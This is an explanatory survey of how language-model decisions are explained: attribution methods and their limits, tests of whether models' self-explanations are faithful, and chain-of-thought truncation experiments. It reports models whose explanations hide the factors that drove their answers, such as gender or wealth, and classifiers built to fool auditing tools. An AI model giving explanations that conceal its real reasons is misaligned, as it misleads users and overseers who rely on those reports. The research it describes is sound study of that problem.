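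When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the network to give every word equal attention, its accuracy score barely fell on news topics (0.964 to 0.960), so attention explains little there. The score fell further on predicting diabetes from hospital notes (0.775 to 0.706). They then gave attention weights from various networks to a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with weights from the ordinary network, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend differently while giving similar answers. The ordinary weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On one of the four tasks, though, the alternative weights worked just as well.

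*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to score input words, since other methods exist for that purpose. This concern is more pressing for today's models because a transformer has many layers of attention, and above the first layer the vector at each token's position already contains information from other tokens. A large attention weight on a position therefore needn't mean that the word there mattered.

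| Method | Access | Model runs for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs | 5,000 in the original timing |
| Exact SHAP | Outputs | 2ⁿ combinations for n parts |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | As many combinations as the user samples |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | 20 to 300, each with a backward pass |
| Attention weights | Activations | 1 |

### What the failures prove

The best-known criticisms of these methods come from experiments on image classifiers, small text networks and models for tabular data. None of the experiments below involved a large language model.

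In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image network's trained weights with random ones and computed the attributions again. A method that describes what the network learned should then give a very different picture. Plain gradients did, but some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same picture as before, apparently because they mostly trace the edges of objects. The methods that failed were therefore unfaithful, but a method can pass and still give wrong attributions, since the test only checks whether they depend on the weights.

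In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built deceptive models that decided real cases by race or another sensitive trait. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP create look unlike real data, so the models could detect them and apply a harmless rule instead. LIME and SHAP then attributed the decisions to the harmless rule. Ordinary models aren't built to do this, but the experiment shows that a perturbation method measures how a model treats altered copies, which may differ from how it treats real people. An auditor who relies on LIME is therefore trusting the developer not to have exploited this difference.

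*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that different methods often rank the features behind the same prediction differently, and that practitioners had no principled way of choosing between them. More than one method may still be right, because they may measure different things, as they did in the example of the smaller of two numbers. But because the rankings differ, a bank could run several methods and report whichever result looks best.

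A more general result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They considered someone who uses a score to predict how the output would respond to a small change in a feature, for example whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant. The theorem covers every method whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline and which treats features separately when the model does. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. It makes two assumptions:

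- The feature can vary around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line behaviour outside it, which is true of moderately large neural networks.

Under these assumptions, any rule for interpreting the scores satisfies sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. No rule can therefore beat ignoring the scores and tossing a coin, which also gives a total of 1. The proof works by keeping the model's behaviour near the real input fixed and changing it far from that input to give the score any chosen value.

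"Not good" shows how this works, although words that are simply present or absent don't fit the theorem's first assumption. Suppose the invented model gave "good" on its own a score of 0.5 instead of 0.9 and was otherwise unchanged. Deleting "good" from "not good" would still raise the output from 0.1 to 0.3. But the Shapley value of "good" would change from +0.1 to −0.1, because it also depends on the model's score for "good" alone, which isn't the text being explained.

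The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether scores mislead about the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images, with single pixels as features, every method was near chance.

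In a study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers concluded that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival results because its Shapley values were near zero. Shapley values near zero don't establish that.

They recommend changing the feature and running the model again instead. They calculate that, if the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to any of ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Checking one specific change to one loan file takes far fewer runs, because the 20,000 cover unknown changes to ten features at once.

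*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, as income and credit limit might be. Two equally accurate models trained on the same data can rely on different features in such a pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must either change between models or leave the two features unranked. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which features matter in general, or whose model is regularly retrained, but less of a problem for the applicant, who wants to know about the one model that refused her.

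### Applying these methods to language models

Language models add difficulties that a film-review classifier doesn't have. One is that removing words may make the text incoherent or change its meaning. If LIME removes two words from "the applicant has no history of late payments", the model may receive "applicant has history of late payments". A chatbot could respond to a garbled prompt by asking what the user meant. The probability of the original answer would then fall, but the drop would mostly measure how the model responds to garbled text.

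Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion altogether. They put every token in the model's vocabulary in the place of the token they want to score, and weight each substitute t by how probable the model finds it given the rest of the prompt:

score = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σₜ P(response | prompt with t) × P(t | rest of prompt) ]

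A high score means the actual token made the response much more probable than a typical substitute would have, and a negative score means a typical substitute would have made the response more probable.

The method needs the probabilities for every token, which chatbots and commercial APIs generally don't provide in full. It also takes a lot of computation. GPT-2, one of the models in the study, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 30-token prompt involves about 1.5 million altered prompts. The team measured the computing time in hours on a supercomputer's graphics processors and suggests that using only the most likely substitutes would reduce it.

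They compared their scores with LIME, deletion and three other methods on six models and seven prompts. One test removed the highest-scoring tokens to see how far the probability of the response fell, and another kept only those tokens to see how much of it remained. In most cases their method was the best or close to it. However, seven prompts is a small sample, and the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

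A chatbot's output is also harder to attribute than a classifier's, because it is a long answer that may differ next time rather than a single number for each category. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, listed symptoms in a prompt, asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini for the most likely disease, and removed symptoms in different combinations. They used a separate language model to score how similar each new answer was in meaning to the original. This method works for any kind of answer, but two answers can be similar overall and still name different diseases. When a single word such as "refuse" expresses the decision, it is better to measure how the probability of that word changes.

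Random sampling also undermines SHAP's main guarantee, that the scores add up to the total. In the Shapley formula, the output for a given set of symptoms appears several times, sometimes added and sometimes subtracted, and these terms normally cancel. They don't cancel if the model answers differently each time. Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee by storing the first answer for each set of symptoms and reusing it, though they warn that this makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging over repeated answers makes the scores steadier but doesn't restore the guarantee.

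Then there is the cost. Even the 29-token prompt about *The Origin of Species* in the first section has about 537 million combinations. A loan file could easily run to thousands of tokens. Naudot and colleagues deal with this partly by scoring whole symptoms instead of tokens, and partly by trying fewer combinations. According to their formulas, ten symptoms need:

| Variant | Model calls for ten symptoms |
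|---|---|
| Shapley values with a fresh answer each time | 10,240 |
| Shapley values with stored answers | 1,024 |
| Combinations within a sliding window of three symptoms | up to 64 |
| Removing one symptom at a time | 11 |

The scores from stored answers stayed closest to the full Shapley values, while those from removing one symptom at a time varied most. Shrinking the window reduced the time taken by more than it reduced accuracy. But accuracy here means agreement with the Shapley value, which can itself have the wrong sign for someone who wants to know what to change, as the "not good" example shows.

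*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts LIME for closed models. The method alters the prompt, measures how far the distribution of answers shifts, and fits a weighted formula to the shifts. The thesis applies it to versions of GPT, Llama and Claude, with 30 or 60 altered prompts in some tests. Running so few prompts is practical, but they can cover only a small part of the possible combinations of changes unless the original prompt is very short.

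Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared three older approaches on DistilBERT, a small transformer trained to classify film reviews. Integrated gradients produced steady scores and gave high scores to words like "wonderful" and "engaging". SHAP's scores varied between runs, and a method that combines attention across layers often gave high scores to punctuation and a special marker at the start of the text. Kancharla concludes that integrated gradients were the most reliable, but judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction, which mostly measures plausibility. If the model did rely on punctuation, the attention scores would be right to highlight it but would still look unfaithful.

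Attribution is harder for models that reason before they answer. Each altered prompt requires a new chain of thought, so each run takes more time and compute. The score for a line of the prompt also combines its direct effect on the answer with its indirect effect through the reasoning. Naudot and colleagues suggest scoring the reasoning steps in the same way as parts of the input, which would at least separate the prompt's contribution from that of the reasoning.

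### Using the scores to decide what to test

Attribution has often found things that nobody thought to look for, giving researchers something specific to check. Besides the newsgroup headers, integrated gradients showed that a question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours kept receiving identical scores, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to a flaw in the network's design.

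Shilpika and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model a short text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. The model gave the right year, 1997, but in a muddled reply. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative attribution score, and the token the model preferred in its place suggested the word "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave the same year in a clear reply.

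A bank could similarly divide an applicant's file into eight entries, such as income, debts and bankruptcies, and score each by its effect on the probability that the model answers "refuse". Eight entries give only 256 combinations, so the bank can test them all. It should keep the individual results, because they show whether one problem alone would have led to a refusal, which the eight scores don't. It could then replace the entries that seem to matter with realistic alternatives, such as smaller debts, and see whether the model still answers "refuse". If the bank tells the applicant that her debts were the reason, it should base that claim on this last experiment.

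## Asking the model why it answered as it did

The easiest way for the bank to find out why its model refused an applicant is to ask the model. Anyone with a chat window can do this, and the model replies within seconds in plain English. The reply is a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it gave an answer. Unlike a list of attribution scores, it can express how one fact depends on another, for example that the debts would have been acceptable with a higher income. But the model generates this statement as it does all its text, one probable token after another, so it is likely to give a plausible reason whether or not that reason is the real one.

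### What the model has to go on

Sarkar objects that a self-explanation is only another run of the model, and thinks a real explanation would have to draw on the activations, weights or training data behind the answer. He calls what models produce an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the process it is supposed to explain. He argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help, because the request may change the answer but gives the explanation no better access to the computation.

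However, the second run shares a lot with the first. When the model writes its explanation, the applicant's file and the refusal are still in the text it is processing, and its weights are the same. Because each token's column takes in information only from earlier tokens, the columns for the file have the same activations as before, and the columns for the explanation can draw on them. Much of what led to the refusal is therefore available to the model. Experiments, including the work on introspection in a later section, are needed to determine whether the model uses any of this or just writes what a bank would usually write.

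A model could also explain its decision correctly without any such access. A stranger could guess that large debts counted against an applicant, just as people who explain their own choices by general theories are right when the theory fits. Sarkar's argument shows only that a self-explanation is not guaranteed to be true.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have caused that answer, but it may still correctly describe what did. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether an answer depended on a piece of reasoning from whether an explanation correctly describes how the model decided. Researchers test whether an explanation is correct by changing the input and comparing the model's new answer with the one the explanation would lead them to expect.

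### Inserting a word

In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed one of the simplest tests. The experimenter inserts a random word into the question and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the word influenced it, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the word.

In one example, Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model gave a probability of 99.8% to the answer that the text left this open. When the experimenters added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model gave 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention the building's colour. Most readers would find this explanation reasonable and would not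 suspect that the word "greyish" had changed the answer.

A model can get a perfect score on this test without explaining anything, by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore check whether explanations mention the words that changed the answer more often than the words that didn't. A correlation can measure this, but correlations behave oddly when few of the inserted words change the answer. On one set of questions, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed Qwen's answer.

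Suppose 14 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer. A model whose long explanations mention all 14, along with 140 harmless words, gets a correlation of 0.28. A model whose short explanations mention 7 of the 14, along with 7 harmless words, gets 0.49, even though it missed half the causes. Siegel and colleagues prefer to ask for explanations of several lengths and combine the rates of hits and false alarms into a score that doesn't depend on how rare the important words are.

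The researchers tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 word insertions for each of three sets of questions about language and common sense. Larger models gave more faithful explanations than smaller ones in the same family, and faithfulness rose with accuracy. But they point out that a good model's true reasons on such questions are usually also reasons that people would approve of. If a loan model reacted to surnames, people would not approve of its true reason. The test is also crude, since an explanation passes if it mentions the inserted word, such as "greyish", for any reason.

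### Changing a whole concept

Concepts such as a person's debts or symptoms matter more in lending and medicine than individual adjectives do. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts instead of single words. They asked GPT-3.5 100 times, in one example, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

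Their full method has five steps:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question several times, changing or removing one concept each time and leaving the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times, with explanations.
4. The researchers calculate how far changing each concept moved the answers, and how often the explanations credit that concept with influence.
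5. They correlate the two across all the concepts in the question.

The size of a concept's effect in step 4 is

effect(C) = (1/n) × Σ D( P(answer | C changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | original question) )

where the sum runs over the n alternative values c′. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A correlation of 1 in step 5 would mean that explanations mention concepts exactly in line with their effects. A negative one would mean that they favour the concepts that matter less. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so the researchers pool information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

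Matton and colleagues applied this to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias. One described a rich man double-checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and cited the ambiguity of what the men were doing. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. The question was as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason. They think the mention of wealth triggered the model's safety training, which teaches it to avoid potentially harmful judgments, but the model's explanations never mentioned this.

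The researchers also tested 30 questions from medical licensing exams, removing concepts from the questions to see how the answers changed. One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food, and asked for the best long-term treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned that she was alert and oriented on arrival, the fact that had the largest effect on its answer.

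| Model and question | Concept | Measured effect | Explanations crediting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bake sale | The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, bake sale | What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patient | Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patient | Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patient | Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

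A doctor who read Claude's explanation would think that the vital signs had mattered most, and might check those and nothing else.

The overall scores on the social-bias questions were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On the medical questions they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. With only 30 questions in each set, the margins of error overlap so much that the order of the models means little. The scores also don't show what kind of influence the explanations leave out. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social-bias questions, but its omissions more often concealed actual bias. In the bake-sale question, it was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one, and its explanations never mentioned either man's income.

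Changing one concept at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test. If the applicant's debts and her bankruptcy are each enough for a refusal, an honest explanation that names both will score poorly. The method also depends on GPT-4o to make clean edits, which it sometimes fails to do.

### Asking for the smallest change

A loan applicant may care less about why the model refused her than about what would have changed the decision. If the model replies that it would have approved the loan with debts under $5,000, she has a target. The bank can check this claim by lowering the debts in her file to below $5,000 and submitting it in a new conversation, where the earlier refusal can't influence the answer.

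Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on such claims. They used questions with few enough possible inputs that they could ask about every one. One set asked whether someone earns more than $50,000, given their age (80 values) and level of education (24 values), for a total of 1,920 cases. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. Because the researchers had the model's answer to every case, they knew the smallest change that would flip any given answer.

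When asked only for a change that would flip their answer, the models nearly always suggested one that worked but was far too large. The suggestions from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, worked every time, but overshot the nearest successful change by 16% of the range of the data for incomes, 42% for houses and 50% for heart disease. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46% of cases. o3 would value such a house above $1.5 million, but an owner couldn't learn from this whether another bathroom would be enough.

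When asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, models often suggested one that was too small. On the income questions, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three sets of questions, models found the exact smallest change 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any set.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models failed because their answers were too unstable for any smallest change to exist, or because they couldn't tell which of two changes was smaller. They found evidence against both explanations: 91% of the failed suggestions from Llama 3.3 70B still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, and o3 identified the smaller change perfectly in a separate test. They found a more likely cause in 30 chains of thought by a version of DeepSeek-R1. The model never tried to predict its own answer to the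 altered case, and often wrote as though some other model were making the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the share of working suggestions only from 21% to 23%. The researchers note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to flip their own answers. Larger models' edits worked more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. This seems to conflict with the earlier study by Mayne and colleagues, who found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success.

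The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Replacing "terrible" with "great" will flip almost any model's judgment of a film review, so a model can succeed through competence in English alone, without any self-knowledge. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how similar the edited text was to the original, but they couldn't know whether a smaller edit would have worked. Their smallest model had one billion parameters, while the smallest in the earlier study had 27 billion, so size may help only up to a point.

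They also asked the models to identify their key reasons before making the edit. This made the explanations look better, because the edits were smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important. But the edits flipped the answer less reliably, so the explanations were no more faithful.

### Holding the model to its own rules

A model's explanation of one refusal doesn't cover other applicants. The bank could instead ask the model for its general rules as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each factor to whatever it influences. *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?* tests whether a model's decisions follow the graph it gave. The model first produces a graph for a task. Then, in new conversations that don't include the graph, the researchers change facts that the graph implies are irrelevant and check whether the decision stays the same. They also check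 whether the model uses information from after the outcome. For example, a model predicting whether a borrower will default shouldn't use a record of debt collectors calling the following year.

In decisions about university admissions and loan defaults, the models frequently broke their own rules. Random variation in the answers didn't fully account for the violations, and reminding the models of their graphs didn't eliminate them. A violation proves that the graph is wrong about the model, but doesn't reveal what rule the model follows instead.

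A related paper, *Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, argues that a biased graph the model follows can be more useful than a fair-looking one it ignores. That seems right. If a bank's model uses postcodes and its graph shows this, a regulator can object. If the graph leaves postcodes out but the model's decisions depend on them, the graph makes the problem harder to find.

### Predicting the model's other answers

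The tests so far mostly look for particular omissions or errors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask how much an explanation tells a reader about the model. Their principle is that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. They measure the improvement as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
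2. The researchers find another real record that differs from the first in at most two respects.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question, the answer to it and the new record, and predicts the first model's answer for the new record.
4. The predictor does this again after reading the explanation.
5. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers score both predictions.

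Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG, is then

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, NSG is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, meaning the explanations removed a third of the errors. The same ten-point rise from 90% would give an NSG of 1, because no errors would remain. Explanations that made predictions worse would give a negative NSG.

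The team tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions, with 1,000 from each of seven sources. The subjects included diabetes, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. On average, each model's explanations raised the accuracy of five predictor models by 4 to 11 percentage points, for an NSG between 11% and 37%. The average NSG ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

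This is good evidence against the strongest form of claim (c), that models cannot truthfully report what caused their answers. If explanations were unrelated to how the models decide, it's hard to see why reading them would help so consistently. But the predictors still missed most of the possible improvement, and randomness in the models' answers explains only some of the shortfall. The researchers calculated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 78%. Predictors who read its explanations reached 36%.

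Some explanations misled the predictors. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The smallest model had the highest rate, but GPT-5.2's was still 7.7%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, killing the men again. The victims' sex, rather than the principle it cited, seems to have determined its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar on the same question.

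On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in race or sex, so concealed prejudice wasn't the usual problem. The researchers think models have trouble describing how they use the factors most relevant to the task.

### Does the model know something an outsider doesn't?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help a predictor more than any sensible discussion of the patient would. They replaced each model's explanations with ones from models outside its family that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the outside model was stronger. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with outside ones. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. The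 team takes this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide.

The advantage is small, since the outside explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what a predictor learns from a self-explanation could therefore be learned from any competent model's explanation of the same case, because different models weigh such cases in similar ways.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of private knowledge with a different method. They trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. Since these were yes-or-no predictions by models with eight billion parameters, the result doesn't contradict the small advantage found in larger models'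 written explanations, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on that advantage.

Even a high NSG wouldn't prove that an explanation describes what happened inside the model. Suppose a loan model reacts to postcodes, and people in certain postcodes tend to have large debts. An explanation that cites debt will often predict the model's decisions on real files, because debt and postcode are correlated. It would fail only on files that don't fit this pattern, and a sample of real files may contain few of those. The test also measures how much explanations help predict decisions on average, which doesn't show whether the explanation given to one applicant is accurate. And it used questions on which the models had no obvious motive to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues say it remains an open question how faithfulness in such cases relates to faithfulness in a model that is trying to hide its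 reasoning.

### Self-explanation against attribution

The methods in the last section can answer the same questions as a self-explanation, but they cost more. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared the two on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as whether "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750" are the same camera. They used Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Each model gave its decision, a score for how much each part of the records had contributed, and a changed pair of records that would have reversed the decision.

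The self-explanations weren't even consistent with one another, as the models ranked the same features differently when asked in three different ways. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and was often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two. The models' scores for single words were often almost unrelated to their scores for the whole fields containing those words. When a model changed words to reverse its decision, on average at most 5% of the changed words were among those it had scored as most important. The scores, the word changes or both must usually have been wrong or badly incomplete as explanations.

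Established attribution methods did significantly better. One was a relative of LIME, and another copied values from other records into the pair until the decision changed. The comparison favours these methods somewhat, because the researchers judged explanations by removing or changing features and rerunning the model, which is how these methods produce their explanations. But this is the right standard for the applicant, who wants to know what would happen if her file were different.

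The attribution methods also needed far more computation. Teofili and colleagues propose a compromise called Ellmer, which prompts the model for its reasons in three ways, keeps the features that come up most often, and runs an attribution method on those alone. The results were about as good as those of full attribution and took as little as a tenth of the computation. The risk is that a cause missing from the model's answers, like gender in the nursing example, may be left out. A bank using this approach should manually add the features it is most worried about.

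### What readers do with a wrong explanation

Readers can't see most of these failures. *Mind the Gap* found that the words models picked out to explain their decisions largely agreed with human judgment but didn't fully match what had driven the decisions. Sarkar cites psychological research in which adding information to a request made it more persuasive, even when the information was irrelevant. He also cites work in which users trusted explanations with no real content. He considers it deceptive design for a chatbot to present its self-explanations as real explanations.

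He suggests that a chatbot should respond to "why?" with a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. This would have helped the lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. But the disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the NSG results, which show that explanations from current models carry some information. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had both people and models predict a model's answers with and without its explanations, and according to Mayne and colleagues, their results were also positive. It would be more accurate to tell users that the explanation is the model's unchecked guess.

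### Choosing a test

For a single decision, it's best to test the explanation directly. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which they gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a short piece of code where the function call "randomNum(10, 2)" returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. The researchers' software generated the hypothesis that the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error. When the software replaced them with "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 runs.

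A bank can do the same with a refusal, running the model 30 times on the original file and 30 times on a copy with smaller debts. It should repeat this for facts that the explanation left out, especially any that would be illegal or embarrassing to rely on. If no single change matters, it should try changing the most likely causes together. Karvonen and colleagues count a behaviour as changed if an edit moves its rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as unchanged if the rate moves by at most 15. Changes between these limits are too ambiguous for their purposes, but a bank shouldn't ignore them, because a postcode that raises the chance of refusal by 20 points is still a serious problem. Each of their automated investigations runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

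Someone choosing between two models can compare their NSG on records like those the models will handle. An auditor who suspects discrimination should change the relevant concept in many files, as Matton and colleagues did, and then check whether the explanations mention it.

All of this assumes that an experimenter can make the edit. They can change an applicant's debts, but they can't easily change something like a model's unstated suspicion that someone is testing it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that explanations are most valuable in such cases, where no experiment on the prompt can check them. Investigators then have to examine the reasoning the model wrote before answering, or its activations.

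## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A reasoning model that screens loan applications might write ten sentences about an applicant's income, debts and payment history before it answers "refuse". Those sentences may have led to the refusal, or the model may have been certain to refuse once it had processed the file. In the second case, claim (d) is true of this answer. An experimenter can test this by changing the reasoning, keeping the file the same, and checking whether the answer changes.

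### Four ways to interfere with a chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for most later work. They had a model with 175 billion parameters write chains of thought for eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then altered the chains in four ways:

- They cut a chain short and forced the model to answer. If the answer is already the final one, the model didn't need the rest of the chain to reach it.
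- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on that sentence.
- They reworded the chain without changing its meaning. If accuracy falls, the exact wording was carrying information that a reader wouldn't notice.
- They replaced the chain with a row of dots. If accuracy holds up, the benefit came from the extra computation and not from anything the text said.

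Rewording the reasoning made little difference, and replacing it with dots gave no reliable improvement over answering straight away. So where the reasoning helped this model, it helped because of its meaning. How often the reasoning changed the answer depended on the task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model's answers with and without the full chain of reasoning differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time.

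Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On most tasks, answers depended more on the written reasoning in a model with 13 billion parameters than in larger ones, probably because larger models can answer more of the questions without writing anything first. Whether the written reasoning affects the answer therefore depends on how hard the question is for the model.

### A truncation example

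In a hypothetical example, a model writes ten sentences of reasoning and then gives an answer. The experimenter cuts off the reasoning after each sentence in turn, adds "the final answer is", and records the probability the model assigns to its original answer.

| Sentences kept | Probability of the final answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 4 to 10 | 0.90 |

The fourth sentence raises the probability of this answer by 0.6 and the last six don't raise it at all, so the model doesn't need those six to reach the answer once it has the first four. If the last six are full of "wait" and "let me double-check", that doesn't show that the answer was in doubt while the model wrote them.

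The last six sentences may still have contributed to the decision, because the model may have another way to do a deleted step. If the seventh sentence works out what share of the applicant's income goes on debts, the model may work out that share internally when the sentence is deleted, and still refuse her.

A sentence that checks the work can also matter without changing the answer. If the eighth sentence confirms the arithmetic, the probability stays at 0.90, but it might have dropped had there been an error. To test this, the experimenter would have to put an error into the fourth sentence, let the model rewrite everything after it, and see whether the model catches the error.

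The first three sentences add little to the probability, but the model might never have written the fourth without them. Truncation always keeps the earlier sentences, so it can't separate their contribution from that of the last sentence kept. A probability of 0.20 after one sentence could mean that the model's forced answers were spread over several options, or that most of them were one other answer, which it later dropped. The experimenter has to look at the forced answers to tell which.

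### Where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, ran this experiment on a large scale. They used three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4) and four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. For each cut they recorded pᵢ, the model's confidence in whichever answer it favoured after i sentences, and checked separately whether that answer matched the final one. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

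i* = the value of i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In the example above, the boundary would be the fourth sentence. Most answers also settled abruptly in the 3,119 chains that gpt-oss-20b wrote for competition-style mathematics problems, where the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

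Before the boundary, the model really did change its answer in a good share of the chains, becoming confident in one answer and later abandoning it. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). Separate attempts at the same problem tended to go through the same wrong answers.

To see whether the text on either side of the boundary mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought by up to five and forced the model to answer.

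| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, errors before the boundary | Answer unchanged, errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The reasoning before the boundary clearly determines much of the answer. The model also uses the later sentences to some extent, since the answer changed in 28% of runs when half the numbers in them were wrong. The paper's word for these sentences, "epiphenomenal", is therefore too strong, because it means that they have no effect. The comparison is also slightly biased against finding an effect of the later sentences. When the errors came after the boundary, the model could still use the correct earlier text, but when they came before it, the experimenters had removed everything that followed.

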